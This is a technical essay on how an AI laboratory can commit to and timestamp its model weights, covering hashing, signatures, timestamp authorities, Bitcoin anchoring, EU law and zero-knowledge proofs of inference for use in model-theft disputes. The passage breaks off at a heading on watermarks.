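Some existing software, such as *gguf-hash*, hashes a model's weights without its metadata, so that editing the metadata doesn't change the digest. *gguf-hash* works on files in the GGUF format and hashes each tensor, then the model as a whole. By default it uses xxHash, a fast 64-bit hash meant for catching accidental changes. This would be a poor choice for a commitment, because a dishonest developer could find two models with the same digest. The tool also offers SHA-256, which is suitable.

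A model's behavior depends not only on its weights but also on its architecture, which specifies how the layers connect, and its tokenizer, which turns text into numbered pieces. For example, an 8,192-by-8,192 table in an attention layer (the part of a language model that relates words to one another) could belong to 64 units of 128 numbers each or to 128 units of 64, and the same weights would give different answers in the two cases. If the laboratory committed only to the weights, it could choose between such readings later. It should therefore write the architecture, the tokenizer and the rules for the canonical format into a description file, and include that file's digest in the commitment next to R.

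A precise description also guards against files that different programs read as different models. Trail of Bits (2023), a security firm that reviewed safetensors, found that people could append other data to a valid file, and that two programs could read the same file differently. The current library rejects files with unlisted data. The format also forbids using a name twice in the header, but according to Hugging Face's documentation, some programs may not enforce this. A developer could therefore commit to a file that one program reads as model A and another as model B, and later claim to have committed to either, even if the hash is perfectly binding. The description should name the program and version that reads the file, and the judge should reject any file that breaks the format's rules.

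### Losing the opening

If the laboratory loses r, it can never open C, even if it still has every weight, because it would have to try up to 2^256 values. A leak of r would do little damage. It would let people who already have a copy of the model check it against C, but nobody could open C to different weights or a different name. It therefore makes sense to keep r in several places, even at some risk to its secrecy.

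The weights are harder to preserve, because a single wrong bit in the 140 gigabytes gives a different root. If the laboratory has also saved the 4.3 megabytes of leaf hashes, it can still show that those hashes produce the original root, R, and that every undamaged block matches its leaf.

A laboratory that had lost every weight could still win case (a), where the rival has the identical file. The judge would rewrite the rival's file in the canonical format, compute its root and combine that root with r, ID and the description file's digest. If the result was C, the stolen copy would have served in place of the lost original. In case (b), the laboratory would have nothing to compare with the fine-tuned copy.

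### Signing a model file

Many developers already sign the models they release, which involves much of the same work as committing to their weights. The main standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists the digest of every file in the model, including its configuration and tokenizer, with one signature over the whole list. NVIDIA signs each version of its models this way, and IBM gives instructions for checking signatures on its Granite models. Mihai Maruseac says on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the model-sharing site Kaggle creates a signature when a user uploads a model.

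OpenSSF recommends signing through Sigstore, an open-source project that lets developers sign without managing long-lived keys. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the training system proves its identity and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log that only allows additions. Anyone who downloads the model can check that its files match the signed list and that the signature came from the expected identity. The developer can watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

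A signature like this is good evidence that a download is genuine, but it differs from a commitment in two ways. The first is that it provides less secrecy, because the signed list contains plain digests with no random value, so anyone who has the list can test a file against it. Users of a public model want to be able to do this, but a laboratory with a private model may not want it to be possible.

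The other difference is that a signature is only as trustworthy as the keys and accounts behind it. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that when a software registry signs whatever its users upload, a release uploaded with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a real one. In *No, not RSA-2048* (3 December 2026), the security company Chainguard describes a worse case in Sigstore itself, which accepted a faulty public key that made one fixed signature valid for every message. With a single stolen token, an attacker could keep producing valid signatures indefinitely, although the certificates are supposed to last ten minutes. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw on the day Chainguard reported it. A commitment has no key to steal, so a thief with all the laboratory's passwords could sign a new model in its name but couldn't make the C from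 March open to different weights.

Current signing software also checks for exact file matches, which is stricter than a theft case requires. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) hashes files and pieces of files but not individual tensors, so re-saving the same weights in another form can make the check fail. OpenSSF plans a second version of the format that can include further signed statements, for example that one model is a quantized version of another. Such statements will help honest developers document their models, but a thief has no reason to sign one.

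Still, a laboratory can use these tools to make a commitment. It can sign the model with its own private key, which keeps the event out of the public log, and then use the digest of the signature file as R in the formula for C. It loses the block-by-block checks and the canonical format, but other people maintain the software that lists the files. The laboratory should also archive that software. Maruseac recalls that early adopters who had used a test format ran into compatibility problems when the project settled on one format for its first release in April 2025.

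## Proving when a commitment was made

The 32 bytes of C don't show when the laboratory computed them. If the laboratory first reveals C in September and says it dates from 2 March, the judge has no reason to believe that date. Someone else has to vouch for it, and the judge has to be able to trust them, perhaps decades later.

### Why a trusted clerk is not enough

*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) starts from the laboratory notebook. An inventor writes dated entries on numbered, sewn-in pages, and a notary stamps the notebook from time to time. Anyone who inserts an entry later will probably leave traces on the paper. A digital file has no paper to show such traces, so Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to date the data itself.

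A laboratory can have a commitment dated by sending a clerk a digest of the model's weights. The clerk adds the date, signs the digest and date together, and returns the result as a certificate. The clerk learns nothing about the model and doesn't need to store anything. This avoids most of the problems of having the clerk keep a dated copy of the weights, which would reveal the laboratory's secrets, take up 140 gigabytes, and might be lost or damaged.

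However, a bribed clerk could sign the rival's digest in September and date it 1 March, and the certificate would look exactly like a correctly dated one. Someone who stole the clerk's key could do the same without the clerk's knowledge. In *Time-Stamping with Binary Linking Schemes*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues conclude from these weaknesses that a secure system can't rely only on keys or other secrets.

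### Linking each certificate to earlier ones

Haber and Stornetta's solution uses the fact that nobody can predict which digests clients will submit. The service numbers its certificates and includes part of the previous one in each. Certificate n consists of

(n, t_n, ID_n, y_n, L_n)

where t_n is the time, ID_n identifies the client, y_n is the client's digest, and L_n is the link to the past:

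L_n = (t_{n−1}, ID_{n−1}, y_{n−1}, H(L_{n−1})).

H is a hash function. L_n contains a hash of the previous link, which contains a hash of the one before it, so each certificate depends on the service's whole history.

Suppose the laboratory's request on 2 March is number 501, and a hospital makes request 502. The hospital's certificate then contains the laboratory's digest. The service also tells the laboratory who made request 502, so anyone who questions the laboratory's date can ask the hospital for its certificate and check. They can then check with client 503, and continue along the chain for as long as they like.

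If the rival bribes the service in September to date a digest 1 March, the certificates already issued to the next clients in March won't contain that digest. To insert it, the rival would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The service can't postdate a certificate, because it would need digests that nobody has submitted yet. The only remaining way to cheat is to invent a chain of false certificates and clients longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

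This depends on clients keeping their certificates. If the hospital has lost its certificate, the laboratory no longer has its best supporting evidence. Haber and Stornetta therefore also describe a version in which each certificate links to the previous k certificates instead of just one. If k is 10 and each client independently has a 30% chance of losing its certificate, the chance that all ten clients whose certificates link directly to the laboratory's have lost them is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million.

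### Witnesses chosen at random

Haber and Stornetta's second scheme doesn't need a central service. The laboratory puts its digest into a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short input into a long, unpredictable output. It reads the output as a list of k names from a public directory of participants. Each of those people signs the digest together with the current time, and the k signatures together are the timestamp.

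The digest determines the witnesses, so the laboratory can't choose people who will lie for it. It can only keep trying new digests until all k witnesses happen to be dishonest. If a fraction ε of the participants are dishonest, this takes about (1/ε)^k attempts. To require at least 2^128 attempts, the scheme needs 39 witnesses if 10% of participants are dishonest, and more than 800 if 90% are.

Haber and Stornetta add that a cheat would also need a plausible document to match the lucky digest. This requirement makes it harder to fake a contract or a photograph, but it doesn't protect commitments, because the laboratory can change C as often as it likes by drawing a new r, and every version will open to the same weights. So k must be large enough to provide all the security by itself.

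The witnesses must also be available when the laboratory asks for signatures, although the scheme could require only most of them to sign. The advantage is that only the laboratory has to keep records afterwards.

### Rounds, trees and newspapers

Following a chain of certificates one by one is slow. *Efficient Broadcast Time-Stamping* (Benaloh and de Mare, 1992) divides time into rounds, such as days. In each round, all participants hash their documents together with the previous round's value, and a tree of hashes combines the results into a single value for the current round. Each participant needs to keep only the round values and the few hashes linking their documents to those values.

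Documents from the same round count as simultaneous. Benaloh and de Mare think this is reasonable, since a patent office could treat two claims that arrive on the same day as simultaneous too. They suggest hashing the authors' names along with the document, as C already does, to stop anyone from copying it and submitting a rival claim that same day.

*Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) also combines many digests into a tree, and proposes publishing the root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so tampering with every copy would be very difficult. With a million digests in one tree, the laboratory needs to keep only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, to connect C to the published root. If the certificates were linked in a chain instead, a challenger might have to check a million of them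 before reaching one they trusted.

Publishing the root in a newspaper greatly reduces the need to trust the service, because a dishonest operator can't change the newspaper after it is printed. Buldas and colleagues point out that the operator could still reorder documents within a round. Their design links individual timestamps so that a verifier can check the order of any two in a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the number of timestamps.

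### Asking a timestamp authority

The two methods that a laboratory is most likely to use today make different choices about whom to trust. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *RFC 3161*, define an internet standard for an honest clerk with a signing key, which they call a time-stamping authority. It works as follows:

1. The laboratory sends the authority a digest, the name of the hash function, and a nonce, which is a large random number used only once. C is already a SHA-256 digest, so the laboratory can send C itself.
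2. The authority checks that it knows the hash function and that the digest has the right length. It does not examine the digest in any other way.
3. The authority returns a signed token containing the digest, the time, a unique serial number, the nonce, and a reference to the policy under which it works. It signs with a key that it uses for nothing else.
4. The laboratory checks the signature, the digest and the nonce. The nonce shows that the token answers this request and is not a copy of an old reply. The laboratory also checks that nobody has revoked the authority's certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to the authority.

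The standard forbids the authority from putting the client's identity in the token, so the token alone links C to a time but not to a client. This is another reason to put the laboratory's name inside C.

The token gives the time to the second or better, and may state a margin of error. If it gives 14:30:00 with a margin of one second, the authority created it between 14:29:59 and 14:30:01. Another token that gives 14:30:01 with the same margin might have been created earlier. Unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens, a judge can tell which of two tokens came first only when their times differ by more than the sum of their margins.

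All of this depends on the authority being honest and keeping its key safe. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that if someone steals the key, nobody can trust any token signed with it, even those signed before the theft, because the thief can put any date on a new token. A complete log of genuine tokens might help distinguish them from forgeries. A simpler protection is for the laboratory to get tokens from two authorities on the same day, since a forger would then need both keys.

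Decades later, a verifier will need the opened commitment, the token, the authority's certificate, and records showing whether and why the certificate was revoked. When an authority closes in an orderly way, it revokes its certificate. Its earlier tokens remain valid if it records the reason, but all of its tokens become invalid if it doesn't. Fassbender (2026), in *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof for Transparency Services*, objects that the verifier depends on other people to preserve the records.

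The laboratory can reduce this risk by saving the records itself on the day it gets the token. When requesting the token, it should also set the option to receive the authority's certificate, which the reply doesn't include by default.

### OpenTimestamps and Bitcoin

OpenTimestamps replaces the clerk with Bitcoin's public ledger. The ledger consists of blocks of transactions, and computers called miners compete to add each new block by computing enormous numbers of hashes. Each block has an 80-byte header containing the hash of the previous header, so anyone changing an old block would have to redo the work for that block and every block after it.

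Peter Todd, who created the system, describes how it works in *OpenTimestamps announcement*. For the laboratory, the steps would be:

1. The laboratory's software joins a random value to the digest of its record, hashes the result, and sends it to public servers. Slides from the software conference FOSDEM give the length of this value as 128 bits and its purpose as privacy.
2. The servers gather everything that arrives within one second into a Merkle tree and send its root to a calendar server, which stores it and promises to get it into Bitcoin. Within about a second, the laboratory has an incomplete proof.
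3. Some hours later, the calendar server puts a digest that covers many such roots into one Bitcoin transaction, and a miner includes the transaction in a block.
4. The laboratory runs an "upgrade" command, which downloads the rest of the proof and saves it in a small file.

The finished proof is a list of instructions of the form "add these bytes before", "add these bytes after" and "hash". A verifier starts with the digest and follows the instructions, and the result must match the number in the block's header that is computed from all of the block's transactions. In Todd's example, the proof for a file containing "Hello World!" leads to block 358,391, from 28 May 2015.

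OpenTimestamps can be free because its trees can be as large as necessary. Bitcoin Magazine's *OpenTimestamps Has Timestamped the Entire Internet Archive* reports that Todd used it to timestamp 750 million files. A tree of that size needs only 30 levels.

The judge doesn't have to trust the calendar servers, because they can't add anything to an existing block. The worst they can do is go offline before the laboratory has completed its proof, and the software reduces this risk by using more than one server. The judge does have to trust that no group of miners had enough computing power to rewrite Bitcoin's history. Fassbender recommends waiting until there are six blocks, counting the one with the record, before relying on a proof. That takes about an hour at Bitcoin's usual rate of one block every ten minutes.

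A date from Bitcoin is much less precise than one from a timestamping authority. A miner writes the time into each block header, and Bitcoin's rules require only that it be approximately right. Todd thinks it is very likely correct to within two or three hours, even if a sizeable minority of miners are cheating, and almost certainly correct to within a day. According to *The Restamp Project*, the OpenTimestamps software rounds times to the nearest day for this reason. Fassbender treats only the block's position in the chain as proven and uses the clock time as a guide.

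If the laboratory submits C late on 2 March, the proof may be dated 3 March. The one-day difference hardly matters in a dispute about a model that appeared in September, but it could matter if the rival has a record from the same week in March.

A verifier in 2056 will need the opened commitment, the completed proof file and the header of the right block, and must establish that this header belongs to the real chain. Fassbender warns against just looking it up on a website, because the site only reports a chain and doesn't demonstrate the work behind it. Running Bitcoin software or checking a stored copy of all the headers is safer. At 80 bytes every ten minutes, 50 years of headers take up only about 210 megabytes.

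Bitcoin might not last that long. If it stopped, the stored headers would remain, but their total work would stop growing, and much faster computers might one day produce a false history with just as much work. A judge would then have to rely on old copies of the headers in many independent archives, much like relying on Bayer and colleagues' newspapers.

Software that makes these proofs does not always check what it should. Fassbender, who operates a commercial timestamping service, admits in a draft that his two systems don't yet wait for six blocks before labelling a record "anchored", and that the checking program he publishes gets its block headers from a single website. A laboratory should keep the proof file and check it with independent software, whatever label a service displays.

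The two methods work well together because a token from an authority gives a precise time, while a Bitcoin proof remains valid even if the authority turns out to be corrupt. Fassbender allows for both without recommending one over the other. Todd designed the OpenTimestamps format so that one file could eventually hold both kinds of evidence.

Neither method limits how many commitments the laboratory can make. Todd gives the example of someone who timestamps two conflicting records of a conversation and later shows only the convenient one. A laboratory could likewise timestamp commitments to a hundred different models and open just one. This trick is of little use for claiming a particular set of weights, because the laboratory still couldn't commit in March to a model that its rival finished in September, but it is more dangerous for anything a cheat could guess in advance. If the laboratory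 posts C publicly under its own name instead of keeping the proof private, other people can at least count its commitments.

### "No later than" and "no earlier than"

Both methods show that C existed by a certain time, but not that it was new. The laboratory could have trained the model two years earlier and waited until 2 March to get a timestamp. Haber and Stornetta point out that if any amount of time can pass between creating a document and dating it, no method can do more than rule out backdating.

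To show that something is no older than a certain time, you have to show that it contains information nobody could have known before then. Benaloh and de Mare compare this to a photograph of a hostage holding a newspaper, which proves that the hostage was alive on the day the newspaper came out. Old information doesn't prove that something is old, just as a photograph of a hostage holding a copy of Magna Carta doesn't prove that the hostage was alive in 1215.

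A public source of fresh random numbers can take the place of the newspaper. The first version of NIST's Randomness Beacon, since replaced by a second, published 512 random bits every 60 seconds. Each value was numbered, timestamped and signed, and it included the hash of the previous value so that even NIST couldn't change old values unnoticed.

The laboratory can include such a value, B, in its commitment:

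C = SHA-256(r ‖ B ‖ ID ‖ R)

Suppose NIST published B at 14:00 on 2 March, and the authority's token for C is dated 14:30 that day. The laboratory must have computed C in that half hour, because it needed B to compute C, and the authority couldn't have dated C before it existed.

Chaining the values stops NIST from changing them later, but it can't stop an insider from revealing one in advance. A cautious laboratory could add the hash of a recent Bitcoin block as a second source. *The Restamp Project* describes using Roughtime, a protocol for getting signed times from servers, to record when each block appeared. This record sets the latest possible date for the block, and a companion project, nist-inject, helps set the earliest.

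Buldas and colleagues describe a similar method for signatures that needs no public source of random numbers. The signer has a timestamping service timestamp a fresh nonce, includes that timestamp in the document, signs the document, and then has the signature timestamped. The signing must have taken place between the two timestamps.

These limits apply to when C was computed or signed, not to the age of the weights. A laboratory could put B into a commitment to an old model. To show that the model was no older than B, the laboratory would have to use B in training, for example to generate the random starting weights, and prove that it had done so.

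In a theft case, the laboratory mostly needs to prove that it made its commitment no later than a certain date. Proving an earliest date can also help when the laboratory gathers evidence about the rival. For example, at 10:00 on 20 September, the laboratory could use the latest random value to pick 200 questions from an enormous collection, send them to the rival's service, and have the answers timestamped at 10:30. The judge could repeat the selection and see that the laboratory had not spent months choosing questions that suited its case. The laboratory would still need other evidence that the answers came from the rival.

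### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

A commitment may have to last for decades, and cryptography doesn't always last that long. Haber and Stornetta contrast timestamps with electronic bank transfers. Breaking the method that protects the transfers doesn't invalidate those already made, but breaking a timestamping method puts every earlier timestamp in doubt. A judge can no longer tell a genuine timestamp from a recent forgery with an old date.

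The laboratory can prevent this by having the old timestamp dated again with a new method while the old method is still secure. Suppose it gets a timestamp in 2026 and renews it in 2030, and someone learns to forge the first authority's signatures in 2035. The renewal shows that the first timestamp existed in 2030, when nobody could have forged it, so its 2026 date still stands. The laboratory has to renew again before each new method fails, for as long as it needs the evidence.

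The new timestamp must cover the old certificate and the document together. The certificate contains only the document's digest, so if people learn to make other documents with the same digest, a new timestamp on the certificate alone won't show which document the client had. Haber and Stornetta at first thought it was enough to timestamp the old certificate, but they corrected this with Bayer a year later.

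For a commitment to weights, the work depends on which part is in danger:

| What may fail | What the new timestamp should cover |
|---|---|
| The authority's signature | C, the token, the certificate and the revocation records |
| SHA-256 | All of these, plus r, the name, the description file and the weights, hashed again with a new function |

If SHA-256 is at risk of being broken, the laboratory must use the weights to rebuild the whole tree with a new hash function. Hashing C with a stronger function wouldn't help, because R is itself a SHA-256 hash. The laboratory can keep everything secret during the rebuild by adding a new random value. A laboratory that has lost the weights can still renew against a failing signature, but not against a failing hash function.

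An attack that can only find new pairs of files with the same digest should not invalidate old commitments, but it would be a clear warning to renew them.

The laboratory's own signature also needs a timestamp. If the laboratory signed C in March and someone stole its key in August, a timestamp on the signature shows that the signature predates the theft. Adams and colleagues advise getting that timestamp within minutes or hours of signing. Todd notes that the thief could use the stolen key to announce that the key had been withdrawn as early as February, which would cast doubt on genuine signatures.

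Adams and colleagues recommend renewing tokens too, because every signing key has a limited life. They say that when the laboratory renews a token, it should have authentic copies of the old revocation lists or ask a notary to confirm the token.

### The findings of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026 make renewal more urgent. According to the two companies, the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies are moving their own systems to post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), three days before the announcement, eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported the US government's call for a faster move.

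Since the announcement names no algorithm, a laboratory can't tell from it whether its existing timestamps are at risk. It can find out which signature method its timestamping authority uses. If that method isn't one of NIST's post-quantum standards, the laboratory should get a second timestamp from an authority that uses one. A Bitcoin proof made at the same time would spread the risk further, because a verifier can check it without relying on any authority's signature.

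Renewal works only if the laboratory renews before anyone can forge the old token, so the judge needs some idea of when forgery became possible. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, and they warn that other people could make similar discoveries. If a laboratory renews a March token in December, a suspicious judge could therefore ask whether somebody could already forge it in November.

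Such a forgery seems far-fetched in most disputes, since the forger would have needed a secret that governments were treating as a matter of national security. Still, the possibility is a good reason to use two unrelated methods from the start. A laboratory that also got a Bitcoin proof in March doesn't have to show when anyone became able to forge the authority's signature.

Newer methods can also fail. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The attack didn't affect any system in use. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on a cryptography blog, explains that the attack takes a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK, and anyone can run the code and see it recover keys. With an open demonstration like this, everyone can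 at least know when to stop trusting a scheme.

### What the law presumes

Under Article 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), known as eIDAS, a court may not reject an electronic timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or because it isn't "qualified". If the timestamp is qualified, the court must presume that its date and time are accurate and that nobody has altered the data. In practice, the rival would have to give the judge a reason to doubt the date, and the laboratory wouldn't have to prove it from scratch.

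Article 42, which appears in Better Regulation's *Requirements for qualified electronic time stamps*, sets the conditions for a qualified electronic timestamp. The timestamp must bind the date to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes to the data. Its clock must follow Coordinated Universal Time. A qualified provider must sign or seal the timestamp, or use an equivalent method.

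*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) adds technical standards under which providers use the RFC 3161 protocol over an encrypted connection, keep the signing key inside a certified secure device, scan their networks for weaknesses every three months, and hire or train staff with expert knowledge. Supervisory bodies presume that a provider meeting these standards complies with the law, but providers may show compliance in other ways.

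The standards also require providers to use hash functions and signature algorithms from a list published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A laboratory that wants both the legal presumption and a post-quantum signature should therefore check that its provider can offer them together.

A proof from OpenTimestamps doesn't get the presumption on its own, as Fassbender acknowledges for his Bitcoin-based design. It can still be evidence, and Article 41 seems to prevent a court from excluding it just because no qualified provider issued it. But the laboratory would have to persuade the judge that the date is right, probably with an expert witness to explain how Bitcoin works.

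The United Kingdom kept both rules of Article 41 in its law after leaving the EU. Its version of Article 42, *Requirements for qualified electronic time stamps*, has the same three conditions. But the Commission's 2025 standards bind only EU member states, so a laboratory that expects disputes in both places should ask whether its provider counts as qualified in each.

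## Using a commitment without revealing the weights

Opening the commitment in full reveals all of the weights, though the value C alone reveals nothing about them. The judge needs a copy of the weights to check them against C, and the rival's experts may also have a right to examine the evidence. In case (c), where the rival has only had answers from the laboratory's model, a full opening could give it the model itself, so the laboratory might reasonably prefer to lose the case.

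There are at least four ways to use the commitment without giving so much away:

| Method | Who sees the laboratory's weights | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted examiner | One outside expert | The expert's honesty and security |
| Opening chosen blocks | The judge sees a small part | That nobody could predict the choice of blocks |
| Attested hardware | Nobody, if the hardware works | The chip maker and the comparison program |
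| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | The mathematics and the checking software |

### A trusted examiner

The laboratory and the rival can both give their files to the same independent expert. The expert rewrites both files in the canonical format, checks the laboratory's file against C, compares the two files and reports only the result. American courts do something similar in software cases, letting the other side's experts read secret source code on a computer with no network connection.

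Giving an examiner both files is the most flexible method, because the examiner can do anything a judge could, including running statistical tests for a fine-tuned copy. It is also the easiest to explain. But it creates one more place where somebody could steal the model, and outsiders have to trust the examiner's result.

### Opening chosen blocks

The Merkle tree lets the laboratory open individual blocks of 1 MiB. If the judge asks for 20, the laboratory reveals about 10.5 million weights, or 0.015% of the model, and the rival reveals the blocks in the same positions in its own file.

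If the files are identical, all 20 pairs match. Even one matching pair would be strong evidence of copying, because two separate training runs would essentially never produce the same 524,288 numbers. The exceptions are blocks that both companies took from the same public model and blocks full of some standard value such as 1. The laboratory shouldn't choose the blocks, since it could pick these exceptions. Instead, the judge can choose the positions using a random value published after both sides have committed to their files.

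The judge learns much less from a mismatch than from a match. Fine-tuning or reordering the units inside each layer can change almost every block. The rival could also commit to a different model and keep running the stolen one on its servers. Opening blocks can't reveal this, because nothing connects the committed file to the answers customers receive.

### Comparing models inside attested hardware

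Some computers can run a program in protected memory and produce signed evidence, called an attestation, of which program is running. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes how to serve a model on these computers. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a small program called a loader. A security chip hashes each stage of the computer's start-up, and a separate key server checks the resulting digest before it releases the decryption key.

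Anthropic designed this for answering customers' questions, but two companies could adapt it to compare their models:

1. The laboratory and the rival agree on a comparison program, which both have read.
2. Each encrypts its weights and keeps the key on its own key server.
3. The machine starts the program and attests to it.
4. Each key server checks the attestation and releases its key.
5. The program checks the laboratory's weights against C, compares the two models, and outputs only what the parties agreed on, such as "match" or "no match".

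With two key servers, neither company depends on the other to check the machine. Anthropic mentions exploring a similar arrangement, in which outside parties validate the code and run their own key servers.

According to the post, not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection. That matters less for comparing weights than for running a chatbot, since an ordinary processor can hash and compare two 140-gigabyte files in minutes. But running both models to compare their inner activity would need the AI chips.

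The main objection to attestation, made in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), is that the parties must still trust the chip vendor's keys and firmware, as well as the chip's resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or power use. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) raises the same concern and adds that the hardware is proprietary and has limited memory. These risks seem smaller for a single comparison in a guarded room than for a public service that attackers can probe for years.

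### How a zero-knowledge proof of inference works

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular answer came from the committed weights, and reveals nothing else about them. The laboratory proves a statement of this form:

"I know weights W and a random value r such that C_W = Commit(W, r) and y = F(W, x)."

Here C_W is a public commitment, x is the question, y is the answer, and F is the exact arithmetic that turns one into the other. The procedure is:

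1. The laboratory publishes C_W once.
2. The judge sends a question, x.
3. The laboratory runs the model and returns the answer, y.
4. The laboratory uses the hidden weights to compute a proof.
5. The judge runs a checking program on C_W, x, y and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects.

The judge can use a random spot check to test many of the model's billions of multiplications at once, without repeating them. For example, a tiny layer might have two inputs, 5 and 6, and four weights, 2, 1, 3 and 4. The outputs are 2 × 5 + 1 × 6 = 16 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. After the laboratory has fixed these outputs, the judge picks a random number, say 10, and combines the outputs into 16 + 10 × 39 = 406. Combining the weights in the same way gives 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 and 1 + 10 × 4 = 41. Applying these combined weights to the inputs gives 32 × 5 + 41 × 6, which is also 406.

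A laboratory that claimed the outputs were 17 and 39 would get 407 and fail. The false outputs 26 and 38 would pass, but only if z is 10, so a laboratory would have to know z in advance to cheat this way. In a layer with 8,192 outputs, at most 8,191 values of z would let a given false claim pass. If z is drawn from about 2^124 numbers, the chance of drawing one of those values is below 2^−110.

Wang uses an identity of this kind to prove matrix multiplications. In practice the software, not a judge, picks z by hashing what the prover has already committed to, so anyone can check the same proof years later. The prover also hides the combined weights (32 and 41 in the example) behind random masks, because a judge who saw enough of them could work out the original weights. The prover can still show that the hidden values agree with C_W.

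These proofs require exact whole numbers, but models normally run on rounded decimals. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that the results then change with the software, the number of requests handled together and the order of additions. Proof systems therefore usually replace the model with a whole-number version, whose answers sometimes differ from the original's.

The proof also needs a different kind of commitment, C_W, which covers the whole-number weights in a special encoding. The laboratory's SHA-256 commitment, C, won't work for this. A laboratory that expects to use such proofs should compute C_W when training ends and put it in the same dated record as C. If it waits until September, C_W will have only a September date.

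It may be possible to repair this omission by proving that the old and new commitments cover the same model. Solberg built a circuit for BLAKE3, another hash function, that takes 2.8 microseconds per 64-byte piece. At that rate, 140 gigabytes would take about 1.7 hours, not counting the time to commit to the data and prove that the laboratory rounded the weights correctly. SHA-256 would need a separate circuit. Asking a trusted examiner to check the link between the commitments is probably easier.

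### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which Anthropic built with researchers from institutions including EPFL and MIT. FlashProve is meant to let a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. A customer could then detect if a routing service had swapped in a cheaper model or an attacker had tampered with the replies.

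The test model was Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main measurements. One H100, a high-end AI chip, proves about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one. Committing to the model takes 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

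Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. FlashProve covers the same number in about nine seconds, but it still uses 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model alone. That is a heavy burden for a service with millions of customers, but not for a lawsuit that depends on a few hundred answers.

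The speed of 110 tokens a second also depends on proving 24 requests together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports 17 tokens a second for a single request, so one full-length proof takes about a minute.

The limits on what FlashProve proves matter more in a dispute. A request can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or around 750 English words. By default, according to Solberg, the proof covers only the single token that the model rates most likely to come next. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but applies a looser standard than requiring each to be the most likely. FlashProve doesn't check the random sampling that chatbots usually use to choose among likely tokens. If a provider cuts a reply short, the proof still passes for the shorter reply.

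The whole-number version of Maverick also had a different most likely token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, then even at the lower rate the two would match at every position in a 100-token passage less than one time in a thousand.

The software is a research prototype. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match. A judge would want an expert to check that they match, or to use the slower second verifier, which is written in Lean.

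### Systems that prove whole replies

Sable's proof covers a complete reply, including the random choices and the point where the reply stops. The judge's random number helps determine those choices, so the provider can't keep generating replies until it gets one it likes. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also covers every generated token, but its tests used smaller models.

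| System | Model | Proving speed | What the proof covers | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 110 tokens a second | One token by default | 17 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 44 tokens a second | The whole reply | 19 seconds |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 2.9 and 1.4 tokens a second | All generated tokens | 1 to 3.7 seconds |

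The speeds are not directly comparable, because the teams used different hardware. Sable's figure is for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, but Sable can handle 16,384.

Sable's main drawback is that its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each proof reveals small random pieces of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model. He therefore recommends the present system only for models whose weights are already public. A dispute might need only 200 proofs, which would reveal one or two per cent of what is needed to reconstruct the model, but they would also reveal parts of the model's internal activity. A laboratory might accept this disclosure if only the judge received the proofs.

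FlashProve-Next, an independent project by Song, tries to produce proofs for the model customers use, rather than for a whole-number version of it. It checks a random sample of the computation and allows for normal rounding errors. Its guarantee is weaker, because at the default settings a provider could generate just under half of its tokens in some other way and still pass. That may be good enough to catch a company cutting costs, but it would leave a judge unsure whether the committed model generated all of the tokens.

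### Proving that a watermark is there

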